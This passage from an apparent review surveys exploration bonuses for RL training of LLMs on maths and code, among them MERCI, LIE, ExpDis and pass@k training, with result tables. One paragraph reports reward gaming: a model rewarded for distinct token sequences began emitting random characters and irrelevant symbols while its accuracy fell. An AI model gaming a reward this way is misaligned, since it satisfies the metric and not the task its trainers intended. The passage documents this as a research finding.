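*Count Counts* gives a bonus for unusual reasoning rather than unusual answers. Its method, MERCI, estimates counts with a *coin-flipping network*. Each time the model reaches a state, the network is trained to predict 20 new random coin flips, scored as +1 or −1. Since the flips are unpredictable, the network's best output for a state visited $N$ times is the average of the flips it has seen there. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After two, the flips have an even chance of cancelling, so the expected square is 1/2. In general it is $1/N$, so the squared outputs can be used to estimate the count. The network gives similar outputs for similar states, so those states share counts. With 20 coins, the estimate of $1/N$ is typically off by nearly a third for well-visited states, even if the network fits its data perfectly.

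MERCI sums these estimates over the attempt and then takes the square root, following O'Donoghue and colleagues' uncertainty equation. The equation is simpler here because the text that results from adding each token is known exactly. But it also includes uncertainty about the reward, and the usual maths reward depends only on the final answer. MERCI therefore uses novelty as a proxy for that uncertainty.

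MERCI then limits the bonus to the 30% of tokens with the highest estimates, excluding isolated tokens, irrelevant code, repetition and strange characters. It also caps the bonus at half the size of the ordinary advantage, so the bonus can halve the penalty for a novel wrong attempt but can't turn it into a reward. If every attempt is wrong, the ordinary advantage is zero and so is the cap. MERCI's bonus therefore has no effect on the problems where Song and colleagues' bonus has the most influence.

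*Count Counts* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its scores over six maths benchmarks, with 8 to 256 attempts per problem:

| Training | Accuracy on one attempt | Success across many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5 | 65.8 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| GRPO with MERCI, adding standard deviations | 41.9 | 66.2 |
| GRPO with MERCI, no noise filter | 38.9 | 63.8 |
| DAPO | 42.2 | 66.9 |
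| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9 | 69.0 |

DAPO is a modified version of GRPO. Both measures improved, so the model didn't simply become more varied. The largest gain across many attempts was on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, where success with 256 attempts rose from 50% to 60% under GRPO, or three more problems out of 30. On three of the other benchmarks, success across many attempts fell slightly.

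Without the noise filter, MERCI did worse than plain GRPO on both measures, so the benefit depends on someone deciding in advance which kinds of novelty are irrelevant. A useful test would keep the filters and caps but replace the counts with random scores, to measure how much the counts contribute.

*Count Counts* also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On a benchmark the model hadn't trained on, MERCI raised GRPO's single-attempt accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0% and its success rate within 16 attempts from 82.9% to 85.6%. Before training, the model's success rate within 16 attempts was 94.6%, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of what GRPO had lost.

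### Counting within one long answer

*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* counts the different ten-token sequences within a single attempt. The count restarts with each attempt, so writing the same solution every time doesn't lower it. An attempt of 1,000 tokens can contain at most 991 different sequences, so the model can raise the count beyond that only by writing more.

The paper argues that ordinary training rarely produces long attempts. If the chance of stopping is at least $\epsilon$ at every token, the chance of writing exactly $L$ tokens is below $(1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $L=8{,}000$, this bound is about 1 in 3,000. But the argument doesn't establish how large $\epsilon$ is. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the bound is 99%, which is too weak to show that long attempts are rare.

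When the model was rewarded directly for the number of different sequences it wrote, that number rose sharply, but the model then began writing random characters and irrelevant formatting symbols, and its accuracy dropped. The paper's method, LIE (length-incentivized exploration), instead penalises wrong attempts that are shorter than a target length, and penalises a ten-token sequence that appears more than ten times. The paper presents this as equivalent to maximising the count in two steps. If it were equivalent, it should have the same problem.

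The main comparison was with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that adjusts whole answers instead of single tokens. These are average accuracies on one attempt at five maths benchmarks:

| Model | GSPO | GSPO with LIE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 56.3 | 58.8 |

On three benchmarks outside maths, the 4B model improved from 66.1 to 67.6. The paper averages accuracy over 32 attempts per problem on some benchmarks, but it doesn't report pass@k. It also reports more variety across attempts during training, but this doesn't show whether the model could solve a wider range of problems.

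The accuracy gains are good evidence for making a model reason longer when it gets a problem wrong, as long as it doesn't repeat itself. They are weak evidence for using counts, because the length penalty alone raised accuracy while making the attempts more repetitive, and the direct count reward produced more novelty but lower accuracy.

### More variety without better results

Several 2026 studies give a novelty bonus only to correct answers, so that a model isn't rewarded for answers that are new but wrong. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures novelty against a fixed copy of the model, because a reference that changed with the model would drift toward whatever the model already does well. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct solutions that differ from each other and also restarts the model from promising partial solutions. Together, these two techniques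 improved Qwen3-1.7B by about 5 points on pass@1 and 7 on pass@16 over GRPO.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, got the opposite result from a bonus for right answers. They added the prediction-error bonus from random network distillation to DAPO. They also tested a method called ExpDis, which gives the bonus to a separate "explorer" model. ExpDis keeps the explorer's shortest right solution to each problem, trains a fresh copy of the original model on these solutions, and then continues with ordinary DAPO. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks, with pass@1 first and pass@64 second:

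| Model | DAPO | DAPO with bonus | ExpDis, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 / 74.6 | 45.1 / 74.4 | 48.9 / 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6 / 81.1 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 29.6 / 60.1 | 29.2 / 59.2 | 32.2 / 64.6 |

The direct bonus slightly lowered both scores on all three models, even though it increased variety. On one benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B gave 9.39 different answers per problem with the bonus and 8.50 without it, and its wording also became more varied. The bonus lowered scores on general tests, such as those of knowledge and instruction-following, to below the original model's. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that a reward for maths can't reveal damage to abilities it doesn't measure.

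ExpDis did better than DAPO with the same number of reinforcement learning updates, which suggests that novelty can help if someone filters the results first. But ExpDis also trains on selected solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. Quadrupling the bonus from its usual weight nearly doubled the explorer's number of different answers, from 12.6 to 23.6, but the final model's fell from 9.9 to 7.9.

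*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit from a novelty bonus. With 64 attempts per problem, the agent trained with the bonus solved four problems that the original model couldn't, but failed on three that the original could solve. The agent trained without the bonus gained five and lost one. This is only weak evidence, because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

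These studies use different models, baselines and measures of novelty, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* found no work comparing the five novelty methods it lists, including MERCI, on a shared benchmark. A higher pass@k also doesn't prove that a model explored more. *SPS* (2026) calls pass@k "only an indirect proxy for exploration" and separately measures how similar the attempts are.

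### Rewarding rare success

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, write that no exploration method has yet become established for this kind of training. They study an alternative that needs no measure of novelty, which is to train the model for pass@k directly. They prove that, when training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, this is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary reward on each problem by

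$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the optimally trained model solves the problem in one attempt. With $k=4$, a right answer counts 2.9 times as much as usual if $p$ is 0.1, but only 0.004 times as much if $p$ is 0.9. The model therefore has little reason to keep perfecting problems it already solves reliably. A wrong answer still earns nothing, however rare it is.
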